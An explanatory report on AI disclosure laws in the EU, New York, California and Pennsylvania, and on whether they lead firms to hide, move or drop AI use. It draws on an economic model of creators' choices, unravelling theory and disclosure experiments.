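# Do AI disclosure rules push AI use out of public view and away from oversight?

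## What AI disclosure rules require and who gets to see AI use

AI disclosure rules, or disclosure mandates, are laws and platform policies that require a firm or a person to say that they have used AI. A mandate's trigger is the fact that creates this duty, such as contact with a customer. In advertising, the rules began with elections. In September 2023, Google announced that political advertisers would have to disclose synthetic content showing real people or events. Rules for ordinary commerce followed. By November 2026, some advertisements had to carry a label in New York, the European Union, China and India, according to *AI disclosure label* (Rijo, 2026).

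Suppose a large retailer in California wants to spend less on customer service. It can use a language model to answer customers in the chat window on its website, or it can keep people in the chat and use the model in the back office to rank complaints for staff. From January 2027, a California statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), will require a notice in the chat window if a reasonable person would probably take the bot for a human. The statute covers only AI that converses with customers, so it doesn't apply to the ranking system. The European Union draws nearly the same line. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* excludes AI that works "solely in the background" from the duty to announce a chatbot. Yet the ranking may matter more than the chat to a customer with a broken boiler, because it affects whether staff deal with the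 complaint today or next week.

Do disclosure mandates lead firms to move AI from customer chat to complaint processing? If so, does the move hide the AI from the people who oversee it, or only from customers? These questions need separate answers because a regulator may be able to inspect a system that no customer has heard of.

A firm has a reason to move its AI use out of public view only if disclosing it would lose the firm sales, trust or funding. This loss is called the disclosure penalty. Failing to disclose AI use can also hurt a firm. The law firm Lewis Silkin describes how shoppers turned on the American retailer J.Crew after they spotted unlabelled AI-generated product photographs on its website. Many of them objected more to the lack of disclosure than to the use of AI.

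Besides posting the notice and carrying on, the retailer can respond in four ways. It can move the model from the chat to ranking complaints, where no notice is required (displacement). It can keep the bot in the chat, give it a human name and not disclose that it is AI, which breaks the law (concealment). It can go back to human agents (withdrawal). Or it can improve the service so that the notice reads better, for instance by having the bot pass difficult cases to a person and saying so (reformulation). Displacement and concealment both leave AI running without customers' knowledge, but a prosecutor can act only against concealment because displacement is legal.

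These responses are hard to tell apart in data because firms keep changing how they use AI for reasons unrelated to mandates. A difference-in-differences study estimates a rule's effect by measuring how much an affected group changed from before the rule to after it, then subtracting the change over the same period in a group the rule did not affect. This works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule.

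### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, is the broadest of the mandates. It divides its duties between providers, who develop an AI system and put it on the market under their own name, and deployers, who use one in their work. The European Commission's *Article 50* lists several triggers for these duties, and a firm can meet one without meeting the others.

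A chatbot's provider must design it so that people who interact with it directly learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to someone reasonably well-informed and observant. Under European Commission guidance, this duty applies only when four conditions are met: the product is an AI system, its design allows a genuine two-way exchange, it communicates with the person without a human intermediary, and the other party is a human being. If a retailer's model drafts every reply but an employee presses send, the AI has not communicated with the customer directly. On a plain reading, the provider then owes no notice, even though the customer may be reading the same words a chatbot would have sent.

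Providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text must also mark the output in a machine-readable form. This duty does not cover source code or output that stays within a closed industrial process. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply for systems already on the market before August, and that deadline has only just passed.

Deployers must put visible labels on deepfakes and on AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The Act uses "deepfake" more broadly than people do in ordinary speech. The term covers objects and places as well as people, and they need not exist as long as they plausibly could. A realistic generated picture of a hotel room might therefore count if viewers would take it for a photograph.

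One duty in Article 50 covers AI that people never interact with. Deployers of a system that recognises emotions, or that sorts people into categories by their biometric data, must tell the people exposed to it that it is in operation, even if it works on recordings afterwards. A retailer that scored callers' anger from their voices would have to tell callers that it was using such a system, but not what the scores were for.

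A voluntary code of practice of 10 June 2026 explains how to meet the duties on marking and labelling. According to Lewis Silkin, providers who sign it commit to at least two layers of marking in most cases, signed metadata and an invisible watermark, and to a detection tool that is generally free. Deployers who sign commit to a visible label, preferably a standard EU icon built around the letters "AI". In a video, the label must appear at the start and again at intervals. These deployers must also co-operate with the authorities and keep internal documents on how they comply. The main benefit of signing is that a firm can show compliance in the same way in every member state. A firm that doesn't sign has to prove that its own measures are adequate, and may face more requests for information.

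The code does not cover chatbot notices. Firms choose their own method for giving them, taking into account the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026).

### Advertising laws in New York, California and Pennsylvania

American states have legislated more narrowly, and several of their laws concern advertising. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first of these, New York's, in December 2025, according to Cooley's *New York Enacts ‘Synthetic Performer’ Disclosure Law for Advertisements* (2026), and it took effect the following June. Advertisers must conspicuously disclose any "synthetic performer" that they know is in their advertisements. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) defines this as a digitally created figure that gives the impression of a human performer but is not recognisable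 as any real one. Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) notes that the requirement applies whether or not the advertisement misleads anyone.

An advertisement can also use AI extensively without needing a label under this law. Generated products, generated backgrounds and AI-written scripts do not require one, and audio advertisements are exempt. An advertiser that does not want to label a generated woman carrying a handbag can show a generated handbag on a table instead, which shifts its AI use to content the law does not cover, at almost no cost.

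California's version, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, closes some of these gaps and opens another. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1050* (2026) covers synthetic voices, so a generated voice-over needs a disclosure. But the rule applies only if the performer appears "prominently", which means demonstrating the product in the foreground, delivering the commercial message, or illustrating or reacting to it. A generated crowd in the background needs no disclosure. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA sponsored the bill. That may be part of the reason the rule covers synthetic performers and not AI in general, since a label that makes synthetic actors less attractive to advertisers helps human actors, whether or not it helps viewers.

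Pennsylvania's Act 99, which Governor Josh Shapiro approved on 22 October 2026, covers AI images, video and audio of any subject in advertisements. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Pennsylvania will require labels on misleading AI ads, with $3,000 fines* that the law requires a label when AI content creates a false impression of the "nature, origin or authenticity" of the goods or services, and that it binds advertisers who act knowingly, recklessly or wilfully. It exempts text-only content, parody and anything evidently fictional.

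It is unclear what this trigger covers. Loeb & Loeb's *A New AI Disclosure Law from Pennsylvania* (2026) offers two readings. The law may require a label on any AI depiction of a product, or only when the advertisement misrepresents the product in some further way. In the second case, the advertisement was probably already illegal, and a label would not make it legal. During the debate, a senator objected that the bill did not specify "false as compared to what", and neither chamber changed the wording. Governor Shapiro described the law as much broader than its text. WHYY's *Pa. is taking aim at ‘AI slop’ in advertisements* (2026) reports that he told Pennsylvanians on Facebook that any advertisement in the state using AI would have to make that clear.

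The state's chamber of business and industry had wanted the narrower law. Its May 2026 memo, *Support Amendment* (Riggleman, 2026), backed an amendment that focused the bill on deceptive uses and added exemptions. Whether the law covers only deceptive uses matters to restaurants in Philadelphia, several of which have been criticized online for AI pictures in their signs and advertisements. If a restaurant generates a picture of a burger that looks just like the one it serves, it is not yet clear whether Act 99 requires a label.

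### Hidden marks and chatbot notices in California

California's AI Transparency Act applies to companies that make generative AI systems, and it has moved away from visible labels. When it took effect in August 2026, it covered systems with more than a million monthly users. Their providers had to put a hidden mark in generated images, video and audio, supply a free tool for detecting it, and let users add a visible label. An amending law, SB 1000, took effect on 30 September. According to the text published by CalMatters (2026), SB 1000 removes the duty to offer a visible label and the user threshold, so the act now also covers small providers.

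The hidden mark remains and must give the provider's name, the system and version, the time, and whether the system created or altered the content. More content will carry a mark as a result, but viewers will learn nothing from it unless they run the checking tool. The legislature said it was worried that visible and hidden information might conflict, which would damage trust in where content comes from and in whether the people and institutions shown in it are authentic.

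The chatbot statute from the opening example, AB 1609, applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with exemptions for hospitals and some others. An older California law already forbids using a bot to mislead people about its identity in order to sell to them. AB 1609 adds a duty to give notice. It also requires large businesses to make a good-faith effort to connect customers to a human agent within 15 minutes of a request, or give them an appointment within a business day. The California Senate Judiciary Committee observes in its analysis of the bill that chatbots save companies the cost of staff, and the duty to keep human agents available reduces that saving. If firms give up chatbots in 2027, researchers will therefore have difficulty telling whether the notice requirement or the human-agent requirement was the reason.

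The table lists each law's terms, based on the texts from the European Commission, the New York State Senate, GovBuddy and CalMatters, and on Stanciuc's account of the Pennsylvania act.

| Rule | Trigger | Party bound | Start | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 50, chatbots | Direct exchange with a person, unless the AI is obvious | Provider | 2 August 2026 | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
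| EU Article 50, marking | Generating synthetic audio, images, video or text | Provider | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for existing systems | Same |
| EU Article 50, labels | Deepfakes; text on matters of public interest | Deployer | 2 August 2026 | Same |
| New York | Synthetic performer in an advertisement, with actual knowledge | Advertiser that produces or creates it | 9 June 2026 | $1,000, then $5,000 per violation |
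| California SB 1050 | Prominent synthetic performer, including a voice | Whoever creates the advertisement and has it published | 1 January 2027 | Same as for false advertising, which is a misdemeanour |
| California AI Transparency Act | Creating or altering images, video or audio with a publicly accessible system | Provider | 2 August 2026; amended 30 September 2026 | $5,000 per violation, each day counting separately |
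| Pennsylvania Act 99 | AI content that creates a false impression of what is for sale | Advertiser | 21 December 2026 | Up to $3,000 |
| California AB 1609 | Chatbot likely to pass for a human | Business with over $500 million in revenue | 1 January 2027 | Up to $5,000, then $10,000 per violation |

### Customers, people affected by a decision, and regulators

Most of these laws require consumer labels, meaning notices for buyers, viewers or users. People affected by a decision, such as a job applicant or a dismissed worker, may also have a right to learn what part AI played in it. Regulators and auditors rely on regulator records, meaning logs, audits, registrations and reports that an authority can inspect, whether or not the public sees them.

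Disclosure can also reach workers without reaching the public or regulators. Under SB 947, another California law of 2026, employers may not discipline or dismiss a worker based on an automated system without human review, and the worker may request the data that the system used, according to the summary in Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026). Suppose the retailer's software scores its warehouse staff and a manager dismisses one of them partly because of the score. The worker can ask for the data, but shoppers get no notice. The summary mentions no duty to send the data to an authority, so a regulator might hear of the system only if the worker complained.

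New York's advertising law has the opposite pattern. Viewers see the label, but the statute creates no register and no duty to report. An official who wants to know how many advertisements use synthetic performers has to look at the advertisements, like everyone else. When an advertiser replaces a generated woman with a generated handbag, viewers lose a piece of information, but the state loses no record because it never had one.

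Some information goes only to the authorities. Under California's AI Transparency Act, a provider that knows a licensee has altered its system so that it no longer complies must either cut the licensee off within 72 hours or give it notice to fix the problem. If the licensee then fails to report that it has fixed the system or stopped using it, the provider must tell the state's Attorney General, but people looking at the unmarked pictures would not know that the system had been altered.

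The complaint-ranking system is harder to classify because a customer whose complaint it ranks last is also a person affected by its output. Customers do not see the system, and the chatbot rules do not require the firm to tell them about it. Whether a regulator can inspect it depends on other law, such as the AI Act's separate requirements for high-risk systems. Article 50 expressly leaves those requirements unchanged, so a firm that moves AI out of its chat window to avoid the notice must still meet any that apply.

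## The case that disclosure rules drive AI use out of sight

A retailer that takes its language model out of the chat window and sets it to ranking complaints keeps part of the saving and has no notice to post. The argument that mandates will lead many firms to do this, or to hide AI outright, has three premises:

- Buyers pay less for a product, or trust its seller less, once they learn that AI had a part in it.
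- AI still cuts the firm's costs or improves its output, so the firm still wants to use it.
- Some uses of AI need no label, and outsiders cannot reliably detect others.

If all this is true, displacement and concealment both let a firm keep the benefit of AI and avoid the disclosure penalty. Critics of mandates often complain of withdrawal too, but withdrawal doesn't drive AI use out of sight, because the firm has stopped using AI.

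Oliver Schilke co-wrote a study of 13 experiments on AI disclosure and trust. He says in Verdict, a technology news site, that openness earns some trust, but the gain may be "overshadowed by the penalty for what you revealed".

Exemptions are easy to find. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), a Utah rule requires sellers that use generative AI to deal with consumers to say so only when a consumer asks. The rule doesn't cover AI that never deals with consumers. Supporters of mandates want some exemptions as well. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosures Are Key to Customer Trust*, 84% of a panel of experts agreed that companies should have to disclose the AI in their products. But panellist Katia Walsh of Harvard Business School saw no need for disclosure when a company uses AI to prepare for a client meeting. Laura Haaber Ihle of Harvard University would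 exempt AI that sorts a company's internal email, but not AI that categorises customers and makes decisions about them. Ihle's rule might well cover the retailer's complaint ranking, which California's chatbot statute leaves out.

Lisinska and Castro (2024) point out in *Why AI-Generated Content Labeling Mandates Fall Short* that anyone can remove a visible watermark with basic editing. People can also generate content with open models that add no watermark, so a missing watermark doesn't show that content was made without AI.

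### Versions of the argument for food, small firms and professionals

People made a similar argument about genetically modified food. Colin Carter and Guillaume Gruère, agricultural economists writing in the magazine Choices (2003), said that buyers read a mandatory label as a warning, so food processors keep modified ingredients below the threshold that triggers it. Scientific American's 2013 editorial *Labels for GMO Foods Are a Bad Idea* gave the same motive for European retailers, which dropped the ingredients "to avoid labels that might drive customers away". These are examples of withdrawal, but Carter and Gruère also noticed that much of the modified food people ate in Europe and Japan, such as cheese and vegetable oil, needed no label. They did not claim that this was displacement, which would mean that producers had moved modified ingredients into those foods because of the rules.

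The best-known critic of AI disclosure rules is probably Daniel Castro of the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, a think tank with industry support. In Michigan Public's *Want to opt out of AI?* (2025), Castro imagines an electrician who uses AI to answer customers' questions about availability. If the electrician has to disclose it, "maybe that turns off the customers", and the electrician stops using it. This is also a form of withdrawal, and it means customers wait longer for a reply.

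Cornelia Walther, a visiting scholar at Wharton, gives a reason to expect people to conceal their AI use. In *Why AI Disclosure Matters at Every Level*, Walther describes a "perverse incentive structure" in which people rate AI work highly when they don't know its origin and mark it down when they do. Narrow self-interest therefore favors staying silent. Walther does not oppose disclosure, however, and thinks this view of self-interest is too narrow because clients who later discover the silence trust the firm less. Walther proposes making disclosure so routine in the workplace that it carries no penalty.

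*The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025), a paper on AI-assisted research in ethics, argues that the stigma of disclosing AI attaches as soon as a paper appears, before anyone knows whether the work is any good. An author loses little by disclosing AI help on a minor paper but could lose a lot on an important one. If that is right, a mandate will produce honest labels mainly on the work that matters least. Rules that depend on phrases like "substantial AI assistance" also let authors deceive themselves. An author who worked out an argument in conversation with a chatbot, then rewrote every sentence, can come to think that the chatbot's help is no longer part of the paper. That comes close to displacement, since the AI use has moved to a stage of the work where the duty to disclose no longer seems to apply.

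Managers can also judge work less favourably when they know AI was used. *GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies* (2025) studied analysts and the managers who judge their work, and found that analysts might lose the advantage GPT gives them if they disclose using it. The same policy benefited managers by making their worries about risk less of a factor in whether they would authorise GPT. An employer could therefore adopt a disclosure policy in good faith and have its analysts quietly ignore it.

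*Shadow AI thrives under punitive social evaluation*, a preprint reporting three studies, comes closest to directly testing whether disclosure rules lead people to conceal AI use. The studies involved 1,678 participants, who applied for a small job with money at stake, and 477 evaluators. Mandatory disclosure substantially reduced visible AI use, but some applicants used AI in ways that avoided both detection and disclosure. Human-resources professionals who did not know about the AI rated those applications highest. Once knowledge of the trade-off spread, nearly twice as many people chose to hide their AI use. These results may not carry over to a large retailer, which, unlike a job applicant, has a compliance department and can be fined.

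Castro expects people to give up AI, while Walther and the job-application studies give reasons to expect them to hide it. None of them predicts displacement, though their premises suggest it. Whether it follows depends on how large the penalty is, how good the alternatives are and how likely a firm is to get caught. A formal model makes these quantities explicit.

### A model in which creators can disclose, conceal or do without AI

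*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) models a platform such as YouTube, where many creators each make one item. An item's revenue depends on how much viewers value it. The platform keeps a fraction r of that revenue as commission, and the creator keeps the rest.

An item made without AI has quality 1 and costs the creator c. An item made with AI has quality v, which can be above or below 1, and costs δc, where δ is between 0 and 1. Viewers who know that AI made an item credit it with only a fraction f of its quality. Wu and colleagues assume that f varies across creators and is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Readers of personal poetry might give an AI poem almost no credit (f near 0), while people looking for a spreadsheet tutorial might not care who wrote it (f near 1).

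The platform also has a detector that recognises AI content with probability β. Without a mandate, creators do not disclose AI use, and the platform labels whatever the detector finds. With a mandate, creators must label AI content themselves. If the detector catches a creator concealing it, viewers lose trust and value the item at only fkv, where k is the fraction of trust that is left. The platform also imposes a sanction p, which might mean removing the item, ranking it lower or cutting off its advertising income. Wu and colleagues call p the penalty, but it is separate from the disclosure penalty, which in this model is the drop from v to fv.

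This example uses r = 0.3, c = 0.5, k = 0.8 and β = 0.6, the values Wu and colleagues use for their charts, and adds δ = 0.4 and v = 1.2. AI work is then a fifth better than human work and costs 0.20 to make instead of 0.50.

| Creator's choice | Payoff | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 − r − c | 0.20 |
| AI, no mandate | (1 − r)[βfv + (1 − β)v] − δc | 0.136 + 0.504f |
| AI, concealed under a mandate | (1 − r)[β(fkv − p) + (1 − β)v] − δc | 0.136 + 0.403f − 0.42p |
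| AI, disclosed under a mandate | (1 − r)fv − δc | 0.84f − 0.20 |

The payoff from disclosing AI use rises steeply with f, because everything the creator earns then depends on how viewers feel about AI. The payoff from concealing it rises about half as fast, because viewers' feelings matter only if the detector catches the item. The payoff from working without AI doesn't change with f.

Because of this difference in slopes, a creator's best choice depends on f. Suppose p = 0, so that a creator who conceals AI use risks only lost trust. A poet with f = 0.1 would lose 0.12 by disclosing, earn 0.18 by concealing and earn 0.20 by writing without AI, so the poet does best without it. A creator with f = 0.5 would earn 0.34 by concealing, 0.22 by disclosing and 0.20 without AI, so that creator conceals. The tutorial maker with f = 0.9 would earn 0.56 by disclosing and 0.50 by concealing, because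 the label does little harm and hiding the AI use would only risk the audience's trust.

The boundaries between the groups are the values of f at which two choices pay equally. With p = 0, concealing pays more than using no AI once f passes 0.16, and disclosing pays more than concealing once f passes 0.77. Raising p makes concealing less attractive, which narrows the middle group from both sides. At p of about 0.305, no one conceals, and creators use no AI below f = 0.48 and disclose above it. A creator whom the detector caught would then lose 0.21 to the sanction, slightly more than an item made without AI earns.

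| | Use no AI | Use AI, don't disclose | Use AI and disclose | Items with an AI label | AI items with no label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mandate | 13% | 87% | 0% | 52% | 35% |
| Mandate, p = 0 | 16% | 61% | 23% | 60% | 24% |
| Mandate, p ≈ 0.305 | 48% | 0% | 52% | 52% | 0% |

When p = 0, the mandate reduces unlabelled AI from 35% of items to 24%, even though the platform imposes no sanction. A critic of mandates might cite the 61% who conceal AI in violation of the rule. But before the mandate, when no rule required disclosure, 87% used AI without disclosing it.

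This fall does not depend on the numbers in the example. Wu and colleagues prove that a mandate always increases transparency, which they define as one minus the share of items that contain AI and carry no label. A mandate makes concealment less profitable because a creator whom the detector catches now also loses trust. Creators who didn't use AI before therefore have no new reason to use it secretly, while some who used it without saying so start to disclose it and a few stop using it.

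Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made a similar point to Michigan Public, saying that police AI already "thrives in the shadows". The foundation supported a California law that requires police departments to disclose when AI helped write an incident report. If police AI use is already hidden before a disclosure rule takes effect, the rule is unlikely to be the cause.

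### Who pays for the mandate, and when the platform stops enforcing it

Creators are worse off under every version of the mandate that Wu and colleagues consider. In the example, a creator's average payoff falls from 0.39 without a mandate to 0.32 with the sanction that ends concealment. Average quality also falls, from 1.17 to 1.10, because the mandate pushes 35% of creators back to human work, which is slightly worse than AI work in this example. More generally, Wu and colleagues find that a mandate can raise average quality only if AI work is worse than human work, and that it lowers quality over much of the range where AI work is better. The model therefore supports Castro's complaint about the electrician.

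The mandate raises the platform's commission from 0.270 to 0.282 per item when the sanction is p ≈ 0.305, which happens to be the level that earns the platform the most. Creators use AI partly because it is cheap, but the platform does not share in that saving. It loses money when a poet with a sceptical audience posts an AI poem that hardly anyone values. The gain depends on enforcement, because a mandate with no sanction would bring in only 0.258 per item, less than having no mandate.

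As AI gets better, the platform has less reason to enforce the rules. If v rises to 1.4 in the same example, ending concealment would take a sanction of 0.44, but the platform earns most with a sanction of 0.37, which leaves 11% of creators concealing AI. At v = 1.5, the platform would prefer to have no mandate. Once AI work is good enough, catching a creator destroys value that the platform would have shared in, so better detection lowers its profit. Supporters of the concealment argument could fairly reply that platforms will choose not to look for the most capable AI.

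Governments don't earn commission, so an attorney general has no such reason to be lenient. But a state is unlikely to have a detector that inspects every item. Wu and colleagues assume that detection always works more than half the time. If the chance of detection were 20% instead of 60%, with everything else in the example unchanged, the sanction needed to end concealment would rise about eightfold, from about 0.3 to 2.4. A $1,000 fine for an unlabelled synthetic performer may not deter an advertiser that expects nobody to check.

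Two of the model's assumptions affect its results in opposite directions. The first is that viewers never suspect creators of hiding AI use, so they value unlabelled AI work at its full quality. Suspicious viewers would value all unlabelled work less, which would make concealment less rewarding but also hurt honest creators who use no AI. The second is that human creators whom the detector wrongly flags can appeal for free and always win. With a detector that is wrong 40% of the time, a real platform would have a very long queue of appeals, and some creators might prefer to avoid it.

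### Adding a use of AI that needs no label

Displacement cannot happen in Wu and colleagues' model because every use of AI needs a label. A creator who wants to avoid both the label and the risk of getting caught has to do without AI. The extension below is this report's own illustration, and its one new number is invented.

Suppose creators can also use AI behind the scenes. AI does the research, plans the schedule and sorts viewers' comments, while the creator writes and performs everything viewers see. The item has quality 1, like other human work, and needs no label. AI lowers the cost from 0.50 to 0.35, so the payoff is 0.7 − 0.35 = 0.35, whatever viewers think of AI. That is more than the 0.20 from working without AI, so nobody works without AI any more.

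Without a mandate, AI-made content has a higher payoff than background use when 0.136 + 0.504f > 0.35, or when f is above 0.42. So 42% of creators use AI in the background and 58% use it to make what viewers see. Under a mandate that rules out concealment, AI-made content must carry a label, and its payoff is higher only when 0.84f − 0.20 > 0.35, or when f is above 0.65. The share of creators who use AI in the background then rises to 65%, and the other 35% make AI content and disclose it.

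The mandate displaces 23% of creators but causes no creators to stop using AI. In the original model, an enforced mandate made 35% of creators stop. Displacement occurs even if the exempt use saves very little. At a cost of 0.45 instead of 0.35, background use still rises from 23% of creators to 54%.

The exempt use also makes the mandate easier to enforce. A sanction of about 0.12 is enough to end concealment, compared with 0.305 without it, because creators who would have lied have a legal alternative that pays nearly as well. Closing the exemption might therefore drive some of them back to concealment.

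The mandate doesn't increase the amount of AI use that viewers don't know about, so these results support the argument less than they seem to. Without the mandate, 42% of creators use AI in the background and another 23% post AI-made items that get past the detector, for a total of 65%. With the mandate, the total is still 65%, all of it in the background. (The totals match exactly only because the model spreads f evenly, and another spread would give a different answer.) But the mandate does change how an outsider could find out about the AI use. A detector, a rival or an attentive viewer can examine a published video for signs of AI, but not the research and scheduling that went into it.

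### What would have to be true

The argument depends on a large disclosure penalty. In the extended example, creators move AI into the background only if labelled AI work loses more than about 35% of its value. If the loss is smaller, they keep using AI and label the work, since AI is better and cheaper. Wu and colleagues spread f evenly from 0 to 1, which assumes that the average audience cuts the value of labelled AI work in half. If real audiences mostly cut it by a tenth, the model has no creators left for a disclosure rule to push into background use.

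Displacement also requires an exempt use that can replace the labelled one. The illustration overstates how easily this happens, because each creator in it picks a single way of working. A retailer can run a chatbot and use AI to rank complaints at the same time. If ranking complaints with AI saves money, the retailer has a reason to do it whether or not the chatbot needs a notice. A retailer that takes down its chatbot in 2027 and keeps ranking complaints has therefore withdrawn AI from one use without displacing it to another. For displacement to occur, the two uses have to compete for the same job. The clearest case is an employee who sends replies drafted by a model, which does the chatbot's job at slightly higher cost.

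Finally, oversight has to be weaker in the exempt role, because otherwise the move hides AI only from customers. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, give the best reasons to think oversight is weaker there. When a company releases a system to the public, users complain about it, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors take it apart. A regulator can learn from all of them without asking the company for anything. When a system stays inside the company, the regulator gets none of this information and may not know the system exists. The system may also change continuously, with no public release to prompt a new check. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) likewise describes internally deployed systems as the least transparent to researchers, though it says there is no public evidence either way on whether companies use them with minimal scrutiny.

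Both papers are about frontier AI, the most capable general systems. Kwon and Casper define internal deployment as use inside the organisation that built the system, so a retailer that licenses a model to rank complaints falls outside their definition. They find that California's and New York's frontier statutes both explicitly address internal use and require quarterly summaries of it, and that the EU's AI Act appears to cover systems a company puts into service for its own use. The weakness they identify is that regulators have few ways to check what a company reports.

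How much oversight is lost in the retailer's case depends on how much people were learning from the chat window. An official learns no more from a notice there than any other visitor to the website does, but the chat itself produces transcripts, complaints and occasional embarrassing screenshots, none of which a ranking system produces. A rule can make up for that by requiring records of AI use wherever it happens. San Francisco now requires every city department to report publicly how and when it uses AI, so a department that moved a model from its enquiry line to its back office would still have to report it.

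## The case that disclosure improves what firms do, or changes little

Some scholars of disclosure expect mandates to lead firms to improve what they sell rather than move AI out of public view. Others think so few people read mandated notices that firms have little reason to avoid them. If either group is right, few retailers will remove a model from the chat window because they have to disclose it.

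### Why good sellers disclose without a law

In a result economists call unravelling, sellers reveal their quality even though no law requires it. Suppose five firms sell AI tax advice, and buyers who knew the quality of each service would pay $100, $80, $60, $40 and $20. Buyers can't tell the services apart, so they pay the average, $60, for any of them. Each firm can prove its quality at no cost. The best firm loses $40 by staying silent, so it discloses. Buyers then know that the silent services exclude the best one, and the price they pay for a silent service falls to $50. The $80 firm now has a reason to disclose too, and so on.

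| Value of the services still silent | Price of a silent service | Next to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| $100, $80, $60, $40, $20 | $60 | The $100 firm |
| $80, $60, $40, $20 | $50 | The $80 firm |
| $60, $40, $20 | $40 | The $60 firm |
| $40, $20 | $30 | The $40 firm |
| $20 | $20 | Nobody |

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, proved that this happens even when there is only one seller. His example is a box that can hold 100 apples. If the label reads "at least six apples", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by promising at least seven. If there is no label, they assume the box is empty. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can hold back data about a product but can't misreport it. Buyers treat whatever he withholds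 with "extreme skepticism", so he does best by disclosing everything.

This kind of disclosure gives firms a reason to improve because prices then follow quality. If the $40 firm improves its service until it is worth $80, and buyers know the quality of each service, it can charge $40 more. If buyers know only the average, the improvement raises that average from $60 to $68, and the firm can charge only $8 more. If the improvement cost $20, the firm would profit from it only if buyers could see it.

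In Grossman's model, a duty to disclose adds nothing to a law against lying, since sellers already disclose everything. The case for a mandate therefore depends on one of the model's assumptions failing:

- Sellers tell the truth, because someone can check their statements afterwards.
- Checking and communicating cost next to nothing.
- Buyers know that the seller has the information, notice when the seller withholds it, and assume the worst.
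- Buyers agree on which products are better.

### What a label reading "AI was used" leaves out

A label reading "AI was used" doesn't indicate quality. If all five tax services carry it, buyers still can't tell them apart, the price stays at $60, and the $40 firm still gets only $8 for an improvement worth $40. A restaurant can lower the calorie count it posts, whereas an AI notice is either there or not, like the label Vermont once required on genetically modified food. A firm with a good service can print its accuracy next to the notice, but it could have done that without a mandate.

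Unravelling might still reveal which firms use AI. Suppose all buyers preferred advice from people. Firms that used no AI would advertise this, and buyers would assume that every other firm used it. A mandate would then reveal only what buyers had already worked out, so it would not harm AI-using firms or give them a reason to move their AI elsewhere.

At least two of the assumptions behind this argument against displacement do not hold for AI use. Buyers disagree about whether AI makes a product worse, as the readers of poetry and the viewers of spreadsheet tutorials did in the last section. They also can't check a claim that a firm uses no AI, since a human agent in a chat window may be pasting in a model's drafts. Grossman's example of a claim too vague to verify is a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world. "We use no AI" is more precise, but a customer would find it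 about as hard to check.

Grossman also argues that a warranty can replace disclosure when buyers can't check quality but can see when a product fails. The tax services could promise to pay any fine caused by their mistakes, and buyers would suspect a firm that refused. A warranty also gives the firm no reason to move AI out of sight, because the firm pays for a mistake whether the AI made it in the chat window or the back office. A warranty works less well if customers can cause the failure themselves, for instance by misreporting their income.

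In a laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), a sender could disclose private information to a receiver, who stood in for a buyer, or withhold it. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Unless they got repeated feedback, many receivers were less suspicious of silence than the theory requires. How much senders withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average.

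In the tax example, if buyers keep paying $60 for services of unstated quality, the firms whose services are worth $40 and $20 stay silent and overcharge by $20 and $40. Requiring firms to state quality would stop this, so the experiment supports mandates over voluntary disclosure. A column on VoxEU, an economics website, concludes that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence".

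The same trusting customers make a mandate easier to break, because they don't treat a missing AI label as bad news and so won't punish a firm that illegally leaves it off. Only detection and fines can then deter the firm. Jin and colleagues' results also make it more plausible that viewers never suspect concealment, as Wu and colleagues assume.

### An experiment with good and bad AI systems

A lemon, in the used-car trade, is a poor product that buyers can't tell from a good one. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested whether disclosure helps people avoid AI lemons. Their 330 participants each made 30 decisions about whether a patch of skin looked cancerous, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was fake. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems, and a correct answer earned 30 coins either way. Good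 systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15% of the time. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, and participants did not know how many.

Some groups saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy score (partial disclosure). All the good systems had a high score, but so did a third of the lemons, so any system with a low score was a lemon, but one with a high score could still be one. A group of 30 people, whose systems included nine lemons, also saw a second score for the quality of each system's data, which removed that doubt (full disclosure).

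With six lemons, someone who picks a system at random earns 13.5 coins per decision on average. Erlei and colleagues assumed that people working alone would be right 55% of the time and earn 16.5 coins, so they would do better alone than by picking at random. Someone who ignores every system with a low accuracy score chooses from the remaining six, four of which are good, and earns 19.5 coins on average, so the score makes using AI worthwhile.

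Participants who saw the accuracy score chose better systems but did not use AI more often. With three lemons in the market, they earned about 36 more coins over ten decisions than people who saw only names, and with six lemons about 24 more. Each gain equals roughly one more correct answer in ten. With nine lemons, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance, but full disclosure raised earnings by 91 coins, or about three more correct answers in ten.

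Even so, people with full disclosure handed only 57.7% of their decisions to AI, although they could identify a system that was right nine times in ten. This cost them 147 coins on average. Erlei and colleagues suggest that these participants may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted AI. A firm that proves its AI is good may therefore still face the disclosure penalty.

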